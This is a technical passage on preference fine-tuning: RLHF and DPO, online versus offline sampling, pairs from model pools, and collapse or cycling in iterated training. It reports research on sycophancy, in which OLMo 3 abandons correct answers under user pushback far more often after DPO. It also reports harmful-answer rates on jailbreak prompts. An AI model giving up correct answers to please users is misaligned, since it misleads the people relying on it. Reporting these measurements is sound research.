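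In the proof, RLHF and DPO both choose the reward function that makes the observed labels most likely. If they choose from the same set of functions, they find the same one, and RLHF's reinforcement learning step only converts it into the policy that DPO finds directly. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' theory, in which RLHF needs less coverage than DPO. That theory limits the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward, so the two methods choose from different sets.

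The data processing inequality also leads to this conclusion. Sampling more responses and scoring them with a reward model cannot create information about people's preferences beyond what was in the labels it was trained on.

Online training still did better in practice. The team trained Pythia models on summarization, using DPO for both online and offline training, with the same starting model, settings and number of updates. In online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. The online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant as the team reduced the amount of preference data.

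One of the follow-up experiments used only summaries sampled from the starting model, with labels from GPT-4o. A round of online DPO from the starting model did no better than offline DPO. This makes sense because the online round only replaced GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's on summaries from the same model. But when the team sampled from the offline DPO policy and trained it for another round, it improved again without new labels from GPT-4o. The reward model had learned something from the reference-model pairs that DPO had not used.

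Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network needs fewer labels to learn a good reward model than a good policy, even if it could represent both. Optimizing against the reward model then restricts the search to policies that are best under some simple reward function, while DPO searches among all policies. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones did.

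If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. The team tested this first with two-word summaries, where online training added at most about one percentage point. The gap also disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures a summary's overlap with a particular human-written one. To judge by that standard, a model would need the human summary, and it could then simply write that summary.

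These tests are weaker evidence than they seem. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset can cover much more of what the policy might write. The coverage explanation therefore also predicts a small gap. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that can't reconstruct the human summaries will score new samples inaccurately, and inaccurate scores don't help online training, whatever their cause. Razin and colleagues' experiment on routes through networks also counts against Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, since the implicit reward models learned to judge routes they could not generate. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others.

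### How much of the gap coverage explains

When an old reward model labels the new samples, online training does not extend the coverage of the original labels. The gaps that Tang, Swamy and their colleagues measured therefore need another explanation, such as the order of training or the relative ease of learning a judge. Much of the evidence that online training beats offline training is of this kind, so it does not directly support the view that developers should keep collecting labels.

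It doesn't support the view that they can stop, either. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy model's accuracy declined as the online policy moved away from the labelled pairs, and the policy's true performance eventually fell. Fresh sampling makes optimization more effective, but in the three-answer example this would only lead the policy to the overrated answer sooner, and correcting that answer's score would require a new label.

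The most useful experiment would give a fixed-sampler method and an on-policy method the same number of fresh labels. Bai and colleagues' controlled comparison comes close. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using 9-billion-parameter Gemma models trained at Google DeepMind. In place of human labellers, it used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. This model labelled one pair for each of up to 200,000 prompts.

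The offline method drew every pair from the starting model. A periodic method, much like Bai and colleagues' procedure, retrained both models from scratch after every 25,600 labels, using all the labels collected so far. According to the paper, shorter periods are known to work better but require more training runs, so its online methods instead make small updates after every 64 labels. The best of these needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. The paper's projected thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

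The tenfold saving reflects more than on-policy sampling, because the best method also estimates its own uncertainty and uses it to choose which pairs to label. A smaller result in the same paper better separates the effect of fresh labels from that of the reward model. When the team used fresh labels to update the policy directly, without a reward model, the policy did somewhat better than offline RLHF but fell well short of online training with a reward model.

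## Pairs written by other models

Sampling from the current policy produces new kinds of answers only as fast as training makes them common. Developers can label such answers immediately by taking them from other models. UltraFeedback, an open dataset of about 60,000 prompts, is a well-known example. Its developers drew the answers to each prompt from four models in a pool of 17 (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *More is Less*). The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models.

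Anyone can train a new model on an existing dataset of pairs written by other models, without generating or labelling anything. But the new model would rarely write many of those answers itself, which limits what it can learn from them.

### What a pool adds

In the three-answer example, reference-model pairs almost never include the bad answer. If half of the responses come instead from weaker models that give the bad answer 10 percent of the time, about 95 of every thousand pairs will compare the bad answer with a different one. That is enough to stop a reward model from overrating it. This works only if the weaker models make the mistakes that training would otherwise teach the policy to make.

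A pool may also contain answers that are better than anything the reference model usually writes. Add a fourth, excellent answer to the example, with a true reward of 4, and suppose that the reference model gives it once in a million tries. Even if the labels reveal its reward exactly, the ideal policy gives it only 0.2 percent of the time at β = 0.5, but 58 percent of the time at β = 0.25. As a rough rule, an answer becomes common once its lead in reward exceeds

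$$\beta \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

For the excellent answer, this is 6.9 points at β = 0.5 and 3.5 points at β = 0.25. If the reference model gave the answer once in a trillion tries, the ideal policy at β = 0.25 would give it only about once in 700,000. Labels on such an answer can still help if it shares features with answers the policy can realistically produce.

### Do the gradients vanish?

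Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, a method for reducing hallucination in models that describe images, make a stronger objection. They argue that DPO learns almost nothing from a preferred response that the reference model would hardly ever write. Their argument uses the gradient of the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

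The weight $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$ determines how strongly the pair affects the policy. As the reference probability of $y_w$ approaches zero, $s_w = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ grows without bound, so the weight approaches zero.

This reasoning keeps the policy's probability fixed while the reference model's shrinks, but in standard DPO the two start out equal, as Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*. At the first step, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are both zero and the weight is one half, whether the reference model gives the response a probability of $e^{-20}$ or $e^{-2000}$. After that, the weight depends on how far training has moved the policy's probabilities from the reference model's, not on how small they were at the start.

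The rest of the gradient tends to be larger for unlikely text. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to that token's own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. It is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9, and 0.999 for a token with a probability of 0.001. Pairs with many unlikely tokens therefore produce large gradients, which can make training unstable. Pushing down an unlikely token in a rejected response also raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it mostly strengthens whatever the model already favoured.

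A more realistic problem is that the policy can reach a low loss without ever writing the preferred response. Suppose the response has 300 tokens and a reference probability of $e^{-500}$, and β is 0.1. Making each token about 10 percent more likely multiplies the probability of the whole response by $e^{30}$. If the probability of the rejected response doesn't change, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training. Yet the preferred response still has a probability of $e^{-470}$. The arithmetic is the same for a long response that the model wrote itself, but the policy already writes similar texts, so a small change in its typical wording is more likely to show up in its output.

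The objection is correct when the policy and the reference model differ at the start of training. If developers first fine-tune the policy on the preferred responses but keep the older checkpoint as the reference model, the policy might initially give $y_w$ a probability $e^{100}$ times the reference model's. If $s_l$ is near zero, the weight at β = 0.1 is only 0.00005. Developers can avoid this by also using the fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference model, as Rafailov and colleagues did for their dialogue experiment.

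### When the label reveals the author

Weights can still collapse early in training, but for a different reason. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the policy wrote every rejected one. The DPO loss, and therefore the weights, fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A simple linear classifier could separate the two sets of responses almost perfectly, so the policy could fit the labels by learning to recognize GPT-4o's writing. When the policy wrote both responses and a reward model chose between them, the loss fell slowly.

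The team trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts. The source of the responses made little difference on general benchmarks but a large difference on safety. The table shows how often 100 jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get around a model's safety training) produced clearly harmful answers, averaged over the six models.

| Source of the two responses | What decided the winner | Harmful answers |
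|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Reward model | 14% |
| Pool of 11 models, including GPT-4o | Reward model | 22% |
| Pool of six models of similar size | Reward model | 28% |
| GPT-4o and the model itself | GPT-4o always wins | 54% |
| A larger model and the model itself | The larger model always wins | 55% |

The evidence against pairs in which the same model always writes the preferred response is strong, although these rows change the labelling method as well as the source of the pairs. The evidence against pooling responses from several models is weaker. On a cruder, keyword-based measure, the pool of 11 models did better than the model's own samples, with a rate of 36 percent against 54 percent (lower is better).

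Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the obvious cues from pairs that set human-chosen responses against one model's own. They separately equalized the average lengths, stripped out formatting, and matched the responses for relevance. The rate of harmful answers was 51 percent before these changes and 49, 60 and 53 percent after them, respectively. The difference between the two sources of responses was therefore subtler than these features.

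Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single cue can give away. Suppose one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, and that they use some irrelevant feature, such as headings, with probabilities $p_c$ and $p_r$. Someone who sees only that feature can guess the label with an accuracy of

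$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the first model uses headings 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, headings alone predict 80 percent of the labels. More data does not help, because new pairs have the same correlation. The overall average can also hide this cue. If the first model uses more headings than the second in mathematics but fewer in conversation, the two gaps may cancel, while headings still predict the labels within each subject.

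When the pairs come from many models and the judge looks only at quality, responses with headings win some comparisons and lose others, so the cue averages out. This does not happen for cues that correlate with quality, such as length when stronger models tend to write longer answers.

### Mixing the two kinds of pair

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, compared pool data with the model's own samples, using the same training method and number of pairs for both. They call the model's own samples "on-policy", but these come from the starting model, so they are reference-model pairs. For each of the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they sampled several responses from the starting model and paired the best with the worst. The pool data was two UltraFeedback responses per prompt. The same reward model labelled both sets.

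Li and Khashabi first broke down the AlpacaEval 2.0 results by type of prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reference-model pairs beat pool pairs by 5.72 points in mathematics and 7.02 in coding, but lost by 2.85 in creative writing and 3.29 in personal recommendations. They conclude that a model's own samples help most when answers are objectively right or wrong, and that pool pairs help more when many different answers could be good. This is plausible, since a model that can sometimes solve a problem can produce both correct and incorrect attempts in its own style, while its stories may all be alike. But the benchmark has only 805 prompts. A category with 100 of them would have a standard error of about 4 points on each win rate, so the two smaller differences could easily be chance.

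Their method, SimpleMix, takes half its data from each source. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on prompts from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, another open dataset.

| Training data | Tülu 3 start, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 start, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1 start, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1 start, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
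| Pool pairs | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| Reference-model pairs | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| Equal mixture | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

Overall, the two sources were about equally good, and the mixture was clearly better than either. It also beat HyPO and Shi and colleagues' tilted sampler, which combine data in more complicated ways. The paper's headline gain of 6.03 points over a single source matches the average for the Tülu 3 starting model alone, while the average for Llama-3.1 is 3.0 points.

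Variety alone does not explain the benefit. Li and Khashabi tried to get more varied responses from Llama-3.1 itself, by raising the sampling temperature or by asking repeatedly for a different answer. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the trained model's win rate slightly, from 26.94 to 26.18 percent. Asking for different answers gave 21.41 percent, below the untrained model. The extra variety was mostly worse answers, whereas a pool can supply answers that are both different and good. Keeping only the best-scoring 40 percent of the pool pairs before mixing improved the results further, which fits this explanation.

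### When to switch from one source to the other

The two sources can also be used in turn instead of mixed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models for two rounds, using either pool data from UltraFeedback or the model's own samples in each round, and tried every combination. The same automatic preference model labelled both kinds of data. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

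| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Pool | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own samples | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Pool, then pool | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Pool, then own samples | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own samples, then pool | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own samples, then own samples | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own samples. Zephyr gained more from pool data at first, but later gained far more from its own samples. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, always did better with pool data, though it hardly improved at all.

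Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model rarely produces a good answer, so its own samples provide little information about what people want and it needs varied examples from other sources. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already writes good answers fairly often and benefits most from comparisons among high-quality ones.

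To test the roles of variety and quality, the team trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than the pool's answers but less varied. In the first round, these pairs raised the win rate to only 13.53 percent, about the same as Zephyr's own samples. After a round of pool data, they raised it to 29.32 percent, while more pool data raised it to 23.77 percent. This fits the explanation, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. Zephyr also started with unusually short answers, and the first round of pool data more than doubled their average length. Zephyr may have partly learned to write more, although the adjusted win rate partly corrects for this.

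The team's test for when to switch needs only a preference model. For each prompt, it compares two of the current model's responses with two from the pool, giving four comparisons. The score is the share of all comparisons that the model's own responses win, and developers should switch to those responses if it exceeds 0.5. One caption in the paper defines the score as the pool's share of wins, but the algorithm requires the model's own share. Before training, Llama-3 scored 0.62, Zephyr 0.40 and Phi-2 0.23. Zephyr's score rose to 0.66 after a round of training on pool data.

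The score correctly predicted the better source in 14 of 15 cases, which covered five models with three starting points each. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own samples. Its score of 0.58 favored its own samples, but it gained 8.5 points from pool data and only 5.5 from its own samples. Many of the other cases involve weak models with win rates below 10 percent, where the differences are small. With another training loss, SLiC-HF, Llama-3 collapsed to 12.66 percent when it trained on pool data and then on its own samples, even though this was the better order according to the test. A stronger pool would also postpone the switch to the model's own samples.

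The advantage of training on a model's own samples varies widely between studies. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-3 scored 6.3 points higher with its own samples than with pool data, while Li and Khashabi found that Llama-3.1 scored 0.6 points lower. Both studies used the same UltraFeedback prompts, but they differed in labelers, sampling settings and model version.

### What open recipes have found

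Open projects publish their data, so they offer some evidence about which parts of a pool recipe matter. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback samples from strong, middling or weak models, and the strength of the models seemed to make little difference. Average benchmark scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, compared with 56.8 before this training and 61.0 with the full dataset. The choice of prompts seemed to matter more, with averages from 56.7 to 58.9, but part of that difference is probably due to size, because the prompt sets ranged from 811 to about 21,000 samples.

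Tülu 3, a set of openly trained models, used a larger and newer pool. Its developers collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from strong models and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. They also included answers from the supervised fine-tuned model they were about to train. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), this gave better results than using only other models' answers, which agrees with SimpleMix.

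In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with the same settings on five open datasets. The Tülu 3 data gave higher average scores than UltraFeedback, 54.0 against 51.4 for a Llama model and 59.6 against 58.4 for a Qwen model. But the Tülu 3 dataset is also several times larger and has different prompts, so these scores don't show that its pool was better. In four of the five datasets, including both of these, only 70 to 80 percent of the labels agreed with an independent reward model's scores. The team combined the best pairs from all five into UltraMix, which is 30 percent smaller than the Tülu 3 dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks.

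### Letting the stronger model win

A cheaper method uses no judge. A larger model writes one response, a smaller model writes the other, and the larger model's response always counts as preferred. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve from such pairs even if it is better than both of the models that wrote them, because preference training uses the difference in quality between the two responses.

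Training the Tülu 3 starting model on responses from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters raised its average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. Without AlpacaEval 2, both datasets give an average of 66.1. The size rule matched GPT-4o's labels on about 80 percent of the pairs, and using those labels instead made little difference.

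The quality gap has to be large enough. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse than it was before training. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because both responses were much better than the trained model's own. Both became less likely during training, so the model was learning to avoid good answers.

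*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another family of open models, illustrates the method's appeal. Fine-tuning the reasoning model on more answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made it worse. The same kind of answers helped when the developers paired them with much worse ones and trained with DPO.

The weakness of the recipe follows from what the labels mean. If model $C$ writes every preferred response and model $R$ every rejected one, the labels record only who wrote what. As Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the reward that best fits them is $\log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the two models' probabilities. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

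$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The result no longer depends on the true reward. Anything $C$ does more often than $R$ becomes more common, whether or not it is an improvement, and a small β exaggerates the difference. Suppose again that $C$ uses headings 80 percent of the time, $R$ uses them 20 percent of the time, and the reference model uses them half the time. At β = 0.5, if nothing else differs, the trained policy uses headings 99.6 percent of the time, more often than any of the three models.

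Geng and colleagues observed this kind of overshoot in a controlled test. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred response always had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81. This supports their claim that a model can improve beyond its examples, but the same mechanism would also amplify a bad habit.

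Blank and colleagues found such a habit in OLMo 3. Its DPO data contain 125,000 pairs in which the chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, 125,000 pairs drawn from 23 models and judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The team asked factual questions that the models answered correctly, then pushed back, for example by claiming that the answer was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model gave up its correct answer 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterwards.

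Training on only the strong-over-weak pairs raised the figure to 35 percent, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6 percent. The judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase. Across 15 pairs of authoring models, the log-ratio of the two models' own rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained model's rate. Yet only 4 percent of the data had more than one turn, and the team found no example of a model wrongly giving in, so checking the pairs one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

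Curci and colleagues question whether the recipe works in general. They took a dataset built with a pool of models and an automatic judge, and replaced its responses with those of one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data improved all six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When Qwen3-4B supplied the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, three of the six got worse, and the others stayed the same or gained much less. For a seventh model, OLMo2-1B, the original data raised the average score by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 on average. Using responses from more than two models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models trained.

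Some of the conflict with Geng and colleagues may come from the choice of models used to write the pairs. The result that matched Tülu 3 used the best of three model pairings, and the other two scored 61.1 and 59.3. But the same pairing also matched the original pool data on a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B, so the method can work. A pool with a judge is the safer default, and developers who always label one model's response as preferred should test for habits that the stronger model has and the weaker one lacks.

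### Recipes from 2026

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses active learning to build preference data, and its datasets gave better results than the original UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 data built on the same prompts. In the paper's tests, a recipe that prefers a stronger Qwen model's response to a weaker one's also scored well, but mainly because of its results on AlpacaEval 2.

Zhang and colleagues' method for image models creates a gap in quality between two responses by changing the reference model's input, so it doesn't need a second model. The model answers once with an enlarged view of the relevant part of the image and once with that part blurred or erased, and the method treats the answer from the enlarged view as preferred.

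Yu and colleagues also work with images, and use other models to write grading checklists instead of answers. They keep the questions on which several models disagree, and have frontier models write a checklist for each one. The model being trained writes all the responses, and a judge scores them against the checklist. This raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 82.7. Choosing pairs only by whether the final answer was right lowered it to 75.8. The model wrote its own responses in both cases, so the 6.9-point difference comes from how Yu and colleagues judged and selected them.

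## When preferences do not fit a single score

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, DPO and reward modelling with unlimited labels reach the same optimum under every sampler that covers all the responses. Pooled human preferences may not follow this model. No set of scores can then match every comparison, so the fitted scores are a compromise, and the sampler determines which comparisons count most. Changing the sampler then changes the policy, however many labels developers collect.

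### How pooled preferences break the model

Preferences can fail to fit a single score even if every labeler is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people and three responses. The first person ranks the responses 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, the second 2, 3, 1, and the third 1, 2, 3. Two of the three people then prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

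*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that cycles also arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. It cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences among annotators requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise labels.

Preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose a prompt has a short answer, a long answer, and a copy of the long answer with a small mistake. People who compare the short answer with either long one decide by length, and 60 percent choose the short one. When they compare the two long answers, 95 percent choose the correct one. Given the short answer's win rate against the correct long answer, and that answer's win rate against the flawed copy, Bradley–Terry implies that the short answer would beat the flawed copy 97 percent of the time, rather than the observed 60 percent.

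The short answer beats both rivals, so it is the overall winner. Social choice theory calls this a Condorcet winner.

### The same preferences under two samplers

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the sampler's influence easy to calculate. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO maximizes the policy's chance of winning against responses from a fixed sampler $\mu$, minus a KL penalty. This is the usual RLHF objective with a response's average win rate in place of its reward, so the optimal policy has the familiar form:

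$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,\beta' w_\mu(y)}, \qquad w_\mu(y)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y'\mid x)\,P(y \text{ beats } y').$$

Here $\beta'$ is one divided by the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger $\beta'$ lets the policy move further. A response has a win rate of one half against itself.

The table shows the formula's results for the three answers, with $\beta'=10$ and a reference model that produces each one a third of the time. The first sampler is the reference model. The second draws the short and long answers 45 percent of the time each and the flawed one 10 percent of the time.

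| Answer | Win rate against the reference model | Resulting policy | Win rate against the second sampler | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.567 | 37% | 0.555 | 62% |
| Long | 0.617 | 60% | 0.500 | 35% |
| Flawed | 0.317 | 3% | 0.253 | 3% |

People's preferences are the same in both cases, but the policy's most likely answer changes. The long answer easily beats its own flawed copy, which raises its average win rate above the short answer's whenever the flawed copy makes up more than 22 percent of the samples.

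DPO makes the same switch. With a KL weight of 0.1, it gives the long answer 90 percent of the probability under the first sampler and the short answer 91 percent under the second. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each response's predicted average win rate against the sampler equal its true one. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by their average win rates, as IPO does. The ranking therefore depends on the sampler, and reward modelling has the same problem.

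Labels that cover bad answers can therefore raise the long answer's score relative to the short one's, even as they stop the flawed answer from being overrated. Developers could reweight the labels during fitting to imitate a different sampler, but they would have to choose which one, and the weights for whole texts vary too much to be usable.

### Choosing a sampler to suit the preferences

Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampler that gives every response some probability, there is a set of preferences for which IPO ranks the overall winner below another response. In their construction, as in the example above, the winner beats both rivals narrowly, while the second response beats the third by a wide margin.

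If developers know the preferences and one response beats each of the others more often than not, they can always find a sampler that ranks it first. Sampling that response almost every time is enough, because the others then lose most of their comparisons. If there is no such response, some sampler still ranks every member of the Smith set above every other response. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it.

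This is of limited practical use, since a developer who already knew the winner would have little need to train a model to find it. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences from earlier comparisons but leave the method to future work. They also point out that a suitable sampler only has to favour better responses, as people and well-trained models tend to do.

For some preferences with a clear order from best to worst, IPO cannot reproduce the whole order with any sampler.

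IPO preserves the order under every sampler if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. All Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this condition. The preferences in this example violate it, because the short answer ranks above the long one but beats the flawed answer only 60 percent of the time, while the long answer beats the flawed answer 95 percent of the time.

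### Better samples make a more concentrated policy

Even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the sampler affects the policy that IPO learns, although it no longer affects the ranking of answers. In the earlier example, where the ordinary, good and bad answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and −3, the good answer's average win rate against the reference model is 0.23 higher than the ordinary answer's. If half of the sampled responses were the bad answer, this lead would shrink to 0.13, because both answers beat the bad one nearly every time. With $\beta'=10$, the policy's probability of giving the good answer would fall from 53 to 29 percent.

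Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive preferences. Shifting the sampler towards better responses widens the gap between two responses if the better one's advantage comes mainly from comparisons with strong responses. They show that this holds among the leading responses when a few good ones compete and a long tail is clearly worse, which plausibly describes language model output. The policy then becomes better at choosing among good answers but less varied.

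For DPO, the paper proves only that a small shift of the sampler towards uniform sampling, or towards the lowest-scored response, reduces a weighted average of the gaps. The proof drops a term that is small only when the gaps are large. The effect disappears when preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

### When repeated training goes in circles

Collecting new pairs from the current policy corrects overrated answers, but it also changes the sampler in every round. Many projects update the reference model too. Chen and colleagues describe both choices with two numbers between 0 and 1:

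$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0.$$

In round $t$, a fraction $\lambda$ of the samples comes from the current policy $\pi_t$ and the rest from a fixed source $\pi_0$. The original reference model stays in place if $\alpha=0$, and the current policy replaces it in every round if $\alpha=1$. Each round is assumed to have unlimited labels and to reach the exact optimum.

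Three responses can form a cycle in which response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each 70 percent of the time. Suppose IPO starts from a policy that gives them 50, 30 and 20 percent, with $\beta'=20$, fully on-policy sampling and a fixed reference model that gives them equal probability. By the fourth round, the policy gives response 1 98 percent. The next round's pairs mostly contain response 1, so response 3, which beats it, rises to 98 percent. Response 2 dominates next, then response 1 again, and the policy never converges.

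The even split is the natural resting point, and the paper derives when it becomes unstable. If each response beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, the policy moves away from the even split when

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\beta'^2\lambda^2}{3}>1 \;\text{ for IPO,}\qquad \alpha^2+\frac{16\,a^2\beta'^2\lambda^2}{3}>1 \;\text{ for DPO.}$$

DPO becomes unstable at a $\beta'$ four times smaller because it works with log-odds, which change four times as fast as probabilities near an even split. If the current policy replaces the reference model every round and some samples are on-policy, both methods are unstable at any $\beta'$.

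The paper also gives conditions that guarantee convergence for any preferences. For IPO, the condition is

$$\alpha+\frac{\beta'\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \tilde A\rVert<1,$$

where $\tilde A$ is the table of win probabilities minus one half, and its spectral norm $\lVert \tilde A\rVert$ measures how far the preferences as a whole depart from even. DPO's condition also depends on the probability of the rarest response in the data. The next table compares the thresholds for the 70 percent cycle, with a fixed reference model and half of the samples on-policy.

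| Method | Convergence guaranteed for $\beta'$ below | Even split unstable for $\beta'$ above |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| DPO | 0.014 at most | 4.3 |

At a KL weight of 0.1, which is a $\beta'$ of 10, IPO would settle and DPO would not. DPO's guarantee requires a KL weight above 70, which is too strict to be useful. IPO's guarantee also weakens as the number of responses grows. With a thousand possible responses and no further knowledge of the preferences, it would require $\beta'\lambda$ to be below about 0.004. The practical advice is to keep a fixed reference model, train less aggressively and mix in samples from a fixed source.

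### When repeated training collapses

If preferences have no cycles, the danger is that the policy ends up concentrated on a single response, as Kim and colleagues found in methods that replace the reference model in every round. Chen and colleagues prove that this concentration happens whenever preferences are strictly strongly transitive, even if they are mild. Suppose people prefer one of two answers 55 percent of the time, and a policy starts by giving each answer half the time. Ten rounds of IPO with $\beta'=10$ and a new reference model each round produce a policy that gives the more popular answer 99 percent of the time.

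A partly fixed reference model prevents complete collapse. When the policy settles, it matches the result of a single IPO round against the final sampler, with the original reference model and an inverse KL weight of $\beta'/(1-\alpha)$. An $\alpha$ of 0.9 therefore has the same effect as reducing the KL weight tenfold.

Chen and colleagues also blame on-policy sampling for the collapse. But their bound for a partly fixed reference model contains the factor $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is zero when sampling is fully on-policy, so the bound does not guarantee collapse in that case. The moving reference model matters more, because it would drive the policy to a single response even if the sampler never changed. DPO collapses in the same way.

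### Tests on human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, it picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability.

This produced strongly transitive preferences for 4,924 prompts and cyclic preferences for 118, or 1.6 percent of all prompts. The team excluded the remaining third, which fitted neither category, and applied the IPO update 3,000 times to each of the others. On cyclic preferences, the policies oscillated more on average as $\alpha$ or $\beta'\lambda$ increased, though individual cases varied widely. On strongly transitive preferences, higher values made the policies nearly deterministic.

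These simulations used four responses and did not involve training a language model. The ratings came from people, but the cycles came from judging different pairs by different qualities, so 1.6 percent is not an estimate of how often human preferences are cyclic. The excluded third may matter more, because preferences can violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle, and the sampler can then change which answer ranks first.

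### Seeking a policy that no rival beats

Munos and colleagues avoid scores. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. It then searches for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. Among the short, long and flawed answers, that policy always gives the short one. In the 70 percent cycle, it gives each response a third of the time.

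The equilibrium also changes less abruptly when the mix of labellers changes. In another of the paper's examples, three groups have conflicting preferences that form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, a policy that maximizes a fitted reward always gives one answer, and a slight change in group sizes can switch it to another. The equilibrium stays close to an even mixture of the answers.

With a KL penalty, the equilibrium is unique, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as the shared target of several algorithms. The equilibrium policy satisfies IPO's formula with itself as the sampler. In the example with short, long and flawed answers, it gives the short answer 64 percent of the time when $\beta'=10$, regardless of which sampler supplied the labels.

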